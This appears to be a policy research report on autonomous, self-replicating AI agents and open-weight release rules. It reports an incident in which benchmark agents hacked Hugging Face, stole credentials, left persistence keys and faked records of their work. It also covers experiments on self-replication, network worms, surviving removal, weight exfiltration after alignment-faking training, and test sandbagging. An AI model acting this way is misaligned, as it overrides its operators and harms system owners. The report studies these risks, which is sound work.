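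From 8 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agent that started the main message board passed its work to a newer one with more computing budget left, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). The newer agent then assigned jobs to hundreds of others. Some agents acted as recruiters, persuading agents with little budget left to join experiments that might help the group, at the risk of failing their own tasks.

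The agents reached the internet and found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. They hoped Hugging Face held clues about how the scoring worked. About 700 agents joined the attack. Between 11 and 13 July, they took control of parts of the company's production systems and copied private data and code. They went from their first foothold to administrator-level access in less than 13 hours. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack was outside their assignment but joined anyway because they thought it would help the group.

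OpenAI first described the motive as stealing test answers. The investigators think the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, since many already believed their tasks were impossible. The agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers days earlier, but didn't do so because they expected the scorer to check their method, a check OpenAI hadn't switched on.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of its own AI monitoring, cut off the attackers on 13 July and announced the incident three days later, before it knew whose agents they were. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried to analyse the attack with hosted commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which let them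 analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days without sending any stolen passwords outside the company.

OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also reported. It had missed some earlier warnings. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity in another run of the same benchmark, and the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop it. In early July, OpenAI found that agents had broken into the software store. It took the store offline, made some repairs and resumed testing on 7 July.

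A new alert came on 19 July, eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face began and six days after Hugging Face ended it. OpenAI linked the alert to the break-in the next day and disclosed both on 21 July. By 23 July it had reported the model family shut down and locked up the weights, but on 29 July it found and stopped another version that was still running. The monitoring OpenAI uses for customers, which it had not applied to its own tests, would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe, according to its final technical report.

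The incident is strong evidence that agents can work together for days without supervision and obtain resources nobody gave them. They used other people's passwords, storage and rented computing to get further with their tasks. Pursuing a passing score was enough to lead them to do this, without any goal of surviving or gaining power. This fits Wiblin's explanation fairly well. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) counts three incidents that summer in which models from OpenAI or Anthropic broke through their boundaries and acted against real systems without authorisation.

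But the agents were still only at level 1. OpenAI paid for their computing and launched each of them, including the successor that took over the message board. Activity dropped sharply once many of the runs ended on 12 July. The agents did not earn money or set up copies of themselves outside OpenAI. They came closest to persisting through the access keys they left in the software store. On 19 July, agents based on another internal model found these keys and used them to regain administrator rights, even though the agents that had left them were no longer involved.

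The investigation also has limits. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts contained small-scale faked records of what an agent had done. The investigators did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

The incident provides much less evidence about open release. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the agents reached the internet but their weights stayed on OpenAI's hardware, so someone could always have shut them down. Agents running a published model on rented machines could not all have been shut down from one place. That inference is reasonable, but it concerns a situation the incident didn't test.

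This case gives some support to openness, since the only open-weight model involved helped the defender. A strict autonomy threshold might have kept GLM-5.2 private, because reading thousands of events and reconstructing an attack is also a long, independent task. But Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. A provider could solve much of the problem by giving verified defenders fewer restrictions, and after the attack OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a programme.

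### What a good cyber test already covers

A good cyber test would have caught the abilities that made the Hugging Face attack possible, and OpenAI was running one when the attack happened. Such a test would also catch the abilities of any agent that spreads mainly by breaking into other people's machines, which is probably the most dangerous kind because it doesn't have to pay for its computing. Meta's cyber rules also cover large-scale automated fraud.

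The test has to cover a whole attack. Commey notes that a model can be good enough to replace other tools for finding software flaws without being able to carry out an intrusion alone. Simulated networks such as "The Last Ones" test that ability better than short exercises do.

Even a thorough cyber test would leave out several things:

- **Honest income.** An agent that writes blog posts or fixes code for money, then rents a server, doesn't need to hack anything.
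- **Endurance.** Cyber tests usually last hours or days. A self-sustaining agent has to renew contracts, replace closed accounts and find new work for months.
- **Teamwork.** Evaluators usually score one run at a time. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents on the message board reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.
- **Obedience.** A hacking score doesn't show whether an agent stops when its operator tells it to.
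- **Recovery.** Whether people can find and remove every copy depends on hosting companies and payment services as much as on the model.

The risk that a weapons test would miss is fairly small for a single agent with poor hacking skills. An agent that supports itself by writing blog posts is annoying and may take work from people, but it isn't a catastrophe. The risk becomes serious if there are very many such agents, or if they turn to crime or become more capable after release.

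An autonomous agent could become more capable without further training. If it already had money, servers and customers, it could switch to a better open model as soon as someone published one. The new model's developer would presumably have tested its hacking ability. But developers usually assume that a person has to download the model and decide what to do with it, so their tests don't cover the possibility that thousands of agents are already running and could adopt it the same day.

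## Can long-horizon autonomy be measured well enough for a release rule?

METR's time horizon is the best available measure of how long a task a model can handle, but it is too imprecise and too general to be the only test of whether a company may publish a model's weights. Reasonable changes in assumptions can double or halve a model's estimated horizon. A long horizon also doesn't show whether an agent could support itself, because a good coding assistant has one too.

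### How METR computes a time horizon

METR introduced the time-horizon measure in March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives further details.

1. METR collects tasks. The suite it used in early 2026 has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and a program that scores the result.
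2. Skilled people attempt the tasks against the clock, typically about four per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two. For 29% of the tasks METR had no valid measured time and used an expert's figure.
3. The model attempts each task six times in a scaffold, with limits on time and tokens. Reviewers check for runs in which it cheated.
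4. METR fits a curve to the results, which relates the model's chance of success to the human time.
5. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%.

The curve has this form:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. A more capable model has a higher α, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β).

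METR (2026) describes a model's time horizon as the amount of continuous human labour that the model can replace with a 50% success rate. A ten-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can run for ten hours, and agents usually finish much faster than people. The people METR times also know little about the project beforehand, so an experienced employee might do their ten hours of work in much less time.

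### Why the 80% horizon is much shorter

According to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes. On METR's curve, its odds of success therefore fell by about 43% each time the task length doubled, so it would have succeeded on about 36% of tasks lasting four and a half hours.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores a simple explanation, in which an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. The 80% horizon would then be about a third of the 50% horizon (log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32), or 44 minutes for GPT-5. The measured 80% horizon is shorter, probably because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Among tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

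The fitted curve may also account for part of the gap. METR (2026) found that mistakes on very easy tasks strongly affect the fit and tend to flatten the curve. For recent models, other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

A rule that required 80% success would set a much higher bar than one that required 50%, even if both named the same number of hours. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and even a few broken tasks would distort the result. On GPT-5's curve, the 99% horizon would be about 30 seconds.

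### The results from November 2026

According to METR's latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with METR's original 2025 estimate of seven months. If the half-life explanation is roughly right, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take just under nine hours.

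The 27-hour figure comes from new, harder tasks, mostly in software, whose answers METR can check. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested.

METR also added open-ended tasks, on which models did worse. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but METR's 27-hour figure doesn't measure their performance on those tasks.

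### An estimate for open models

METR's public log of measurements, which runs to May 2026, shows no open-weight models added that year. The last one added was Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025. One obstacle is that METR keeps most of its tasks private, so to test an open model it needs a hosting company that runs the model correctly and stores none of the data.

Without a direct measurement, the horizon of the best open models has to be estimated from their lag behind closed ones. In July, AISI estimated this lag at four to seven months. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a four-month lag divides the horizon by 2.2 (2^(4/3.6)) and a seven-month lag divides it by 3.8 (2^(7/3.6)). Open models would then have horizons of roughly 7 to 12 hours. Other estimates of the lag give a wider range.

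| Estimate of the lag | Months behind | Horizon if the best closed model has 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.1 | 18 hours |
| AISI, short cyber exercises | 4 | 12 hours |
| Mozilla, time horizons | 4.4 | 12 hours |
| Raschka, Amazon Ergo | 5.7 | 9 hours |
| AISI, simulated networks | 7 | 7 hours |

This calculation is rough because AISI measured hacking, while METR mostly measures other software work. Seven hours may be the better guess about autonomy because the simulated networks require sustained work, although AISI considers that result less certain.

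Other evidence on the lag is mixed. Willison (2026) notes that Moonshot's own benchmarks put Kimi K3.1 Pro about level with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which suggests a short lag. But METR found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models had autonomous abilities similar to those of the best models from late 2024. An eight-month lag today would put the horizon at just under six hours.

### How precise a cutoff could be

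Suppose a law forbade publishing any model with a horizon above eight hours. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Opus 4.5 would pass if the law used the estimate but fail if it used the upper end of the interval, so the law would have to specify which one counts.

The uncertainty grew as models approached the limit of the test. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model completes nearly every task, the remaining few strongly affect the curve, and the human completion times for the longest tasks are more often guesses. Lee (2026) warned in April, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. In May,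 METR added a notice that figures above 16 hours were unreliable on that suite.

Harder tasks help, but timing people on them takes a lot of labor. Having four people attempt each of fifty 40-hour tasks would take 8,000 hours of skilled work, or about four years for one full-time employee. At the current pace, models' horizons would double more than a dozen times before one person finished, so METR would need a large team or have to rely more on estimates.

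The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human times were consistently too high or too low. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

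The doubling time of the time horizon matters most for forecasting, but a release rule depends on the horizon's length. An error of a factor of about 2.4 in either direction would widen the estimate for open models from 7–12 hours to about 3–29 hours.

Nguyen and Fithian also point out that equal multiples of task length don't always represent equal progress. For AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder than tasks that take two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This would matter a great deal for a cutoff of 20 minutes but less for one of ten hours, because difficulty rises more steadily with length among longer tasks.

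### Scaffolds, repeated attempts and incentives

A horizon is measured for a model in a particular scaffold with a particular budget. The choice of scaffold may matter less than expected. METR (2026) compared its standard scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the specialised coding tools from Anthropic and OpenAI, and found that the companies' tools did no better for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. But the comparison covered only two closed models, and people can keep building better scaffolds for an open model after its release.

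Budget is harder to specify in a rule. louismegatron calculated that Chinese open models could match the leading closed models of late 2025 on METR's tasks if they ran twice, and would still cost less. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, so a 50% success rate rises to 75% with two attempts.

With two attempts, a model needs only a 29% chance on each to succeed half the time overall. If its success rate fell with task length as steeply as GPT-5's, the second attempt would make its horizon almost three times longer. The real gain would be smaller because attempts are not independent. A model that always fails a task, for example, gains nothing from a second try. The user also needs a way to tell which attempt worked. Still, nobody can limit how many attempts the owner of a downloaded model pays for, so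 a test with a small budget would underestimate what the model can do.

A release rule would also give companies that want to publish a model's weights a reason to seek a low score, whereas today a long horizon is good publicity. A company could lower the score by using a poor scaffold or a tight token limit, or by training the model less on topics in the test. Reducing hacking data in training, as Moonshot did, could shorten a model's horizon on METR's suite, which includes cybersecurity, without making the model worse at running a business for months.

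Time-horizon measurements are easier to game when they rest on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's earlier suite had only 14 samples at some of the task lengths that mattered most. About 15% of the tasks are public, and when METR left these out, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%. An independent evaluator with private tasks and a generous budget would be harder to fool than a developer's own staff. METR says an evaluation takes at least one or two weeks, which is short enough to fit before a release.

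Models might distort the results too. In a November 2026 study summarised in METR's *Notes*, researchers had AI agents explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. This is mainly a problem for tests of propensity, since the study doesn't show that models fail capability tests on purpose. But a model that recognised a release test and preferred to be published could underperform. Adversarial fine-tuning that rewards success on similar tasks would probably reduce this problem.

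### Checkable tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are cleaner than most real work because they are self-contained and a program can check the answers. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when people judge the whole result rather than rely on automatic tests. In a March 2026 study, maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

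*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the horizons that forecasters extrapolate from benchmarks with figures from AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. At the OpenAI ratio, a benchmark-based horizon of seven hours would correspond to about 13 minutes in actual use.

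The true difference is probably smaller. Naam's benchmark figures are conversions from Epoch AI's general capability index, so METR did not measure them directly. Some of the companies' internal tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. Even so, a lawmaker would have to decide which kind of work to base the cutoff on, because a model could be far above it for one kind and far below it for another. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

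A self-sustaining agent would face both clean and messy tasks. Installing software on a new server is clean, because the software either runs or doesn't. Finding customers and persuading a bank to unfreeze an account are much messier, so METR's figures probably overstate how well an agent could do them.

### How quickly a fixed number goes out of date

If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year. If a government set the threshold at 54 hours, twice the current best, closed models would reach it in less than four months and open models about four to seven months later. A law that took a year to pass could be out of date before it took effect.

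Meta adopted a two-hour autonomy checkpoint in April 2026, eight months after GPT-5 had passed two hours at 50% success. Meta requires consistent success, but at the current rate of progress this higher standard delays models reaching the checkpoint by less than a year.

People who study the trend closely can also misjudge it within weeks. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and gave an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. By March, with Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original prediction, although METR used a different set of tasks. A regulator who had rewritten a rule in March might have overreacted.

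If the harm depends on an absolute level of ability, a fixed cutoff doesn't become wrong when models pass it. A pathogen, for example, is no less dangerous when more models can describe it. But nobody has shown which time horizon would make an agent dangerous, so a government that raised its cutoff every few months would only be keeping up with the models on the market.

### Useful assistants and self-sustaining agents

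A release rule based on the time horizon would mostly restrict useful models. Of two agents with ten-hour horizons, one might fix software overnight under a company's supervision, while the other rents its own servers with no one supervising it. Both may run on the same model. METR's tasks measure skills that both agents need, such as correcting mistakes and keeping track of a plan, so the score can't distinguish between them.

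A short horizon doesn't rule out a self-sustaining agent either. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. An agent that writes a blog post, collects the payment and starts again could run for a year without doing a long task, provided its scaffold tracks its accounts and bills.

Such an agent most needs reliability at a few essential jobs. If it has to renew its server every week and succeeds 99% of the time, it has a 59% chance of lasting a year (0.99^52). At 80%, it has less than a 1% chance of lasting 21 weeks. A 50% horizon gives little information about this reliability, and METR can't measure the 99% horizon accurately.

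Horizons are more informative about replication, which requires an agent to complete a connected series of steps. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and judged that the model was unlikely to pose a risk through "rogue replication". METR based this judgment partly on the horizon and partly on information from OpenAI that the model had no important changes in its design or training incentives. It did not treat any particular horizon length as proof of danger.

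That reassurance no longer applies to the best open models. Even the low estimate of seven hours is above the top of METR's range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which was just under six. Their horizons are no longer short enough to justify assuming that they can't replicate themselves in the real world. Evaluators would have to test earning and replication directly to find out whether they can.

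## Can models acquire resources and keep themselves running?

Models can now install working copies of themselves on machines they have access to. In simplified tests, several open-weight models have also broken into a machine and then installed a copy there. There is much less evidence that models can earn a steady income, pass identity checks or keep their copies running when people try to remove them.

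An agent can get computing power by renting servers, which requires earning money and getting past any identity checks, or by breaking into other people's machines, which takes little money and no proof of identity. Either way, it must then install a working copy of itself and keep enough copies running as people remove them.

Most of the detailed experiments from 2026 study theft, although a good cyber test should already catch agents that spread by hacking.

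### Earning money

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is the best test of whether agents can do paid work. It gives them real freelance projects, which Qu and colleagues say include 3D animation, game development and architectural design. An agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

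All three models are closed. Moonshot's open model Kimi K3.1 Pro scores about the same as Opus 5.5 on Moonshot's own benchmarks, so an open model might also score near 21%. But this is a guess, because a model that does well on benchmarks its developer chose won't necessarily do well at animation or architecture.

When an agent starts one of these projects, a client has already described the job and agreed to pay for it. A self-sustaining agent would have to find the client, win the job against people with good reviews, revise the work when the client objects, and collect the money. Failure also has worse consequences in a market than in a benchmark, because an agent that fails on 59% of its projects will get bad reviews and win fewer jobs, unless it learns which projects it does well and turns down the rest.

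Air and colleagues estimate that renting an A100, a data-centre chip that can run a model with 27 billion parameters, costs $1–2 an hour, or $168–336 a week. An agent that takes on $200 projects and gets paid only for professional-standard work would have to win about 34 to 67 projects a week to pay for the chip at a 2.5% success rate. At the higher score of 41.3%, it would need only about two to four. The index doesn't measure how often clients would hire the agent, but if it won one in fifty jobs it applied for, it would still have to send 100 to 200 applications a week.

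The calculation also understates the agent's expenses, because the strongest open models don't fit on one chip. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for Kimi K3. Air and colleagues' figures imply a price of $2.50–4 an hour for an H100, a newer chip, so renting 64 would cost about $27,000–43,000 a week. Many agents could share such a system, and a slower one would cost less, but a new agent with a few hundred dollars could not start by renting one. It would more likely depend on a company that hosts the model.

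Qu and colleagues pointed out in April 2026 that no comprehensive benchmark measured revenue and costs together. An agent can finish a job and still lose money on it if it uses too many tokens.

Agents can also obtain money without permission. The Live Science article *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mentions a December 2025 study by scientists linked to Alibaba, in which an agent broke out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency. But someone else was presumably paying for the agent's computing, so the case doesn't show that it could have covered its own costs.

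### Identity checks and rented servers

An agent has no legal identity, so it would struggle to open an ordinary bank account. But it could pay some cloud companies in cryptocurrency, as Qu and colleagues note. The number of useful companies that don't check identity may therefore matter more than whether an agent can fool a check. An agent that deals only with those companies would have fewer places to find work or host itself.

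The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that paying this way doesn't make an agent autonomous, since administrators can still shut down its servers.

RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in April 2025, tested whether models could obtain resources, get hold of a model's weights, install them on new machines, and persist there. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. That threshold is fairly low, since a model with a 7% chance of success on each independent attempt would meet it (1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 0.52).

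AISI tested these tasks separately rather than in one run. A model that succeeded half the time in each of the four areas would complete all four only about 6% of the time (0.5^4). The results are also old. Air and colleagues report that the replication ability AISI measured rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, and models have improved a lot since.

The more recent replication experiments mostly skip this stage. Air and colleagues, for example, set up the machines themselves, so their agents never had to open an account or pay a bill. Testing this need not be difficult. If a few hosting companies cooperated, evaluators could give an agent a wallet and see whether it could rent a server.

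### Installing a working copy

In December 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University announced that AI systems had crossed a "red line" by replicating themselves. According to a review of the study, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in 50% of attempts and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B in 90%. Both were open-weight models, weaker than the best closed models of the time.

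The setup removed most of the obstacles. The model already had access to the place where the copy would run, so it didn't have to earn money, rent a machine or get past a password. This made the task closer to installing software than to escaping. According to the review, the system did not technically meet the standard for autonomous replication that Kinniment and colleagues proposed in 2023. Still, the study showed that open models could do the copying step, and in a 2025 follow-up, a Qwen model with only 32 billion parameters succeeded in 70% of attempts.

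Air and colleagues made the task harder by telling each agent to break into a particular server and install a complete copy of a model on it. A run counted as a success only if the copy then responded to requests. The results below leave out runs in which the agent refused the task.

| Model | Weights | Runs without a refusal | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Open | 25 | 0 (0%) |
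| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Open | 31 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Open | 47 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 48 | 16 (33%) |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 47 | 0 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 | Closed | 85 | 0 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 36 | 12 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 36 | 29 (81%) |

The open models copied their own weights, but the closed models had to install Qwen3.5-122B-A10B because their own weights stay on their companies' servers. The closed models' scores are most useful as a forecast of what open models will do once they catch up. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, so if open models trail by four to seven months, as AISI estimates for cyber tasks, they should have reached its level by about September.

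Breaking in was often easier than installing the copy. Opus 4.5 gained full control of the server in every run it didn't refuse, and Opus 4.6 did so in 97%. Opus 4.6 produced a working copy five times as often, a difference that a cyber test ending at server control would miss. This is good evidence that replication needs its own test, even for agents that spread by hacking.

Some of the failures would also be fairly easy to fix. The largest Qwen model took control of the server in 64% of runs but produced a working copy in 19%. Once copying had begun, runs usually failed because the model ran out of room in its context (the text it can consider at once) or a file transfer timed out. A better scaffold could prevent many of these failures.

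Copies can make further copies. The largest Qwen model succeeded in 19% of runs against a first server, 9% against a second and 6% against a third, each with a different weakness. The researchers started each new stage from a successful copy, so an agent with only one try at each server would get through all three about 0.1% of the time. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to others in the United States, Finland and India. The process took 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. This was a single successful chain, so it doesn't show how often others would succeed.

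Air and colleagues acknowledge that they simplified the setup considerably. Each server had one fairly simple flaw and no defences, the agent knew where to find the flaw, and the website on the server held login details that real websites rarely expose. Each server also needed powerful enough chips and, for the largest model, about 119 gigabytes of free storage. They think the main obstacle would probably be finding suitable machines on the open internet.

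### Spreading through a network

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could find its own targets within a network. The agent used an open-weight model small enough to run on one accelerator, and the test took place in a simulated company network of 33 machines. In 15 seven-day runs, the agent copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network. Only 44% of individual attacks succeeded, but the copies kept trying new approaches on machines where earlier attacks had failed.

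Most of these copies included the agent software but not the model. Only five of the machines were designated as having an accelerator, so agents on the others sent their questions to a model running elsewhere. In the main experiment, the researchers actually ran the models on chips shared between several simulated networks. In a separate test of full copying, including the model, 22 of 32 attempts (69%) succeeded.

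The agents made so many mistakes installing software that the researchers built special tools to help them copy themselves. With these tools, 88% of takeovers led to a new copy. Evaluators who use only a basic scaffold could seriously underestimate an open model's ability to replicate.

Every machine on the network had at least one weakness, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. Even so, the agent reached only about three new machines a day. A security team that cleaned and repaired machines at that rate could roughly have kept up, although a real outbreak could involve many networks at once.

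In a study for Anthropic, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) examined replication on much cheaper hardware. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes how Zhou and Freeman bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and ran a 26-billion-parameter model across them. The model produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day. At that speed, a million-token job would take about a month.

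Zhou and Freeman found that models with up to 30 billion parameters can do many of the individual steps of replication but make mistakes when they have to do them all in order. One model with 9 billion parameters got itself running on eight of nine types of hardware. GLM-5.2, a more capable open model, could complete the whole process in a simplified test. Saxton reports that it reached all eight simulated devices in four of five trials.

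These results probably overstate what GLM-5.2 could do in practice. The researchers removed some security steps, as Reuters also reported in *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Zhou and Freeman themselves call the success rate an upper bound. The rate is also imprecise, because four successes in five trials are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 28% to over 99%.

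The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records a more basic objection, that the model controlling the process ran elsewhere and so did not replicate itself. This criticism is fair because a model that directs the spread from a powerful computer has shown that it can plan and carry out the steps, but people could still stop it by turning off that computer.

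Zhou and Freeman accept that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". They predict that small models will match GLM-5.2's performance on the test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They also predict that small models able to copy their own weights between such devices may follow soon after. A population of these models might take days to double, but it would have no central point where anyone could shut it down.

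### Surviving removal

To persist, an agent has to start new copies of itself faster than people remove the old ones. Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested part of this in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025). They gave agents access to a cluster, a group of computers with software that starts and stops copies of programs. Each agent had to keep an online service available while an automatic process kept shutting down copies of the service. Adding copies in the same place helped only briefly, because the process removed those too. The agent could keep the service available only by setting up a separate copy that the process didn't control.

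Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in seven of ten trials, the best result of any model. DeepSeek-V3 was the best open model, with five of ten. Most of the other open models never succeeded, usually because they kept adding copies that the process would soon remove.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), version 1.5 of the team's risk report, presents the same scenario and seems to report the same experiment. The two teams overlap, and their figures match for every model that appears in both main sets of results, except that the two rows for Qwen3-32B are swapped. The later paper therefore doesn't confirm the earlier one. It gives results for 21 models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which made 90 copies over ten trials but escaped the process in only two. It also tests newer models, such as Kimi K2 and GPT-5.2, for other risks but not for this one.

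The scenario involves a mild form of removal. The agents already had permission to start copies, and the automatic removal process followed a fixed routine without searching for copies it had missed. Copies of closed models also still depended on the developer's servers.

Human defenders would search more widely, but they might start late. Companies typically take ten days to detect an intrusion, and Air and colleagues' agents took 30 to 60 minutes to make a copy, so an agent could make hundreds of attempts before it was detected. But copying a large model involves big file transfers and heavy use of expensive chips, which a company might notice sooner than an ordinary break-in. Neither Air and colleagues nor Guan and colleagues included defenders trying to remove the copies, so their experiments can't show which effect is larger.

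### Strong and weak evidence

The strongest evidence is for the steps that resemble ordinary software work, and the weakest is for those that depend on other people's decisions.

| Part | Best result | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Complete paid work | 41.3% of freelance projects (closed) | Demonstrated for some kinds of work |
| Find clients and get paid | $200 in a week from blog posts, reported by one developer | An anecdote |
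| Pass identity checks | No success rate in the experiments above | Largely unmeasured; some companies may not check |
| Rent computing power | RepliBench's tasks on obtaining resources | Older models, with each task scored separately |
| Install a copy on an accessible machine | 90% (open) | Demonstrated since 2024 |
| Break into a machine and install a copy | 33% (open), 81% (closed) | Demonstrated only on machines with planted flaws and no defences |
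| Survive removal | 50% (open), 70% (closed) | Demonstrated only against a simple automatic process |

High scores on separate tasks would not prove that a model could support itself, because it would have to do all of them repeatedly and pay for its mistakes from its own income. The gaps in the table shouldn't reassure developers much either. They may exist because researchers have put more effort into studying hacking, rather than because models have failed at tasks such as renting a server.

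### Capability and propensity

Most of these tests measure what a model can do (its capability) rather than what it tends to do (its propensity). A test by Zhang and colleagues shows how much the two can differ. They put each agent in charge of a busy online service and told it to keep response times acceptable. The instructions didn't mention replication, but the agent could reduce the load by starting more copies of itself.

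Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5 72B and Anthropic's closed model Claude Sonnet 4 both copied themselves in all ten trials. Qwen made more copies than the job required every time, while Claude never made extra copies. Both models would get the same score on a capability test, although Qwen used far more of the company's computing power.

The ranking of the two models reversed when the automatic process began shutting down their copies. Claude Sonnet 4 made too many copies in 90% of trials, and Qwen did so in none. A developer that had tested propensity only in the first scenario would have been wrong about which model was more likely to make too many copies in the second.

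Small changes to the instructions also had large effects. When Zhang and colleagues told agents not to use the cluster's resources, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself, and the rate for OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 90% of trials to 20%. Claude Sonnet 4 still copied itself in every trial. When the researchers added that an agent would be shut down if it failed, o4-mini's rate rose to 30%. They describe this as a worrying sign of self-preservation, but the difference is one trial out of ten. In the scenario with the automatic process, the agents were told to keep the service available, so they could simply have been following instructions when they made copies.

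There is little evidence that models replicate without such a prompt. According to Air and colleagues, AISI has reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as the models' ability to replicate increased. This is reassuring for models as their developers release them, but much less so for open weights, because anyone with the weights can tell the model to sustain itself.

Refusals are an unreliable obstacle. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 62% of the time in the first stage of Air and colleagues' experiment, never in the second, and 78% of the time in the third. The researchers could get around its refusals by describing the task differently.

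Owners can also change the model's propensities through training. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy out its own weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. If training on documents can have this effect, a low propensity score before release is weak evidence about the versions other people will make.

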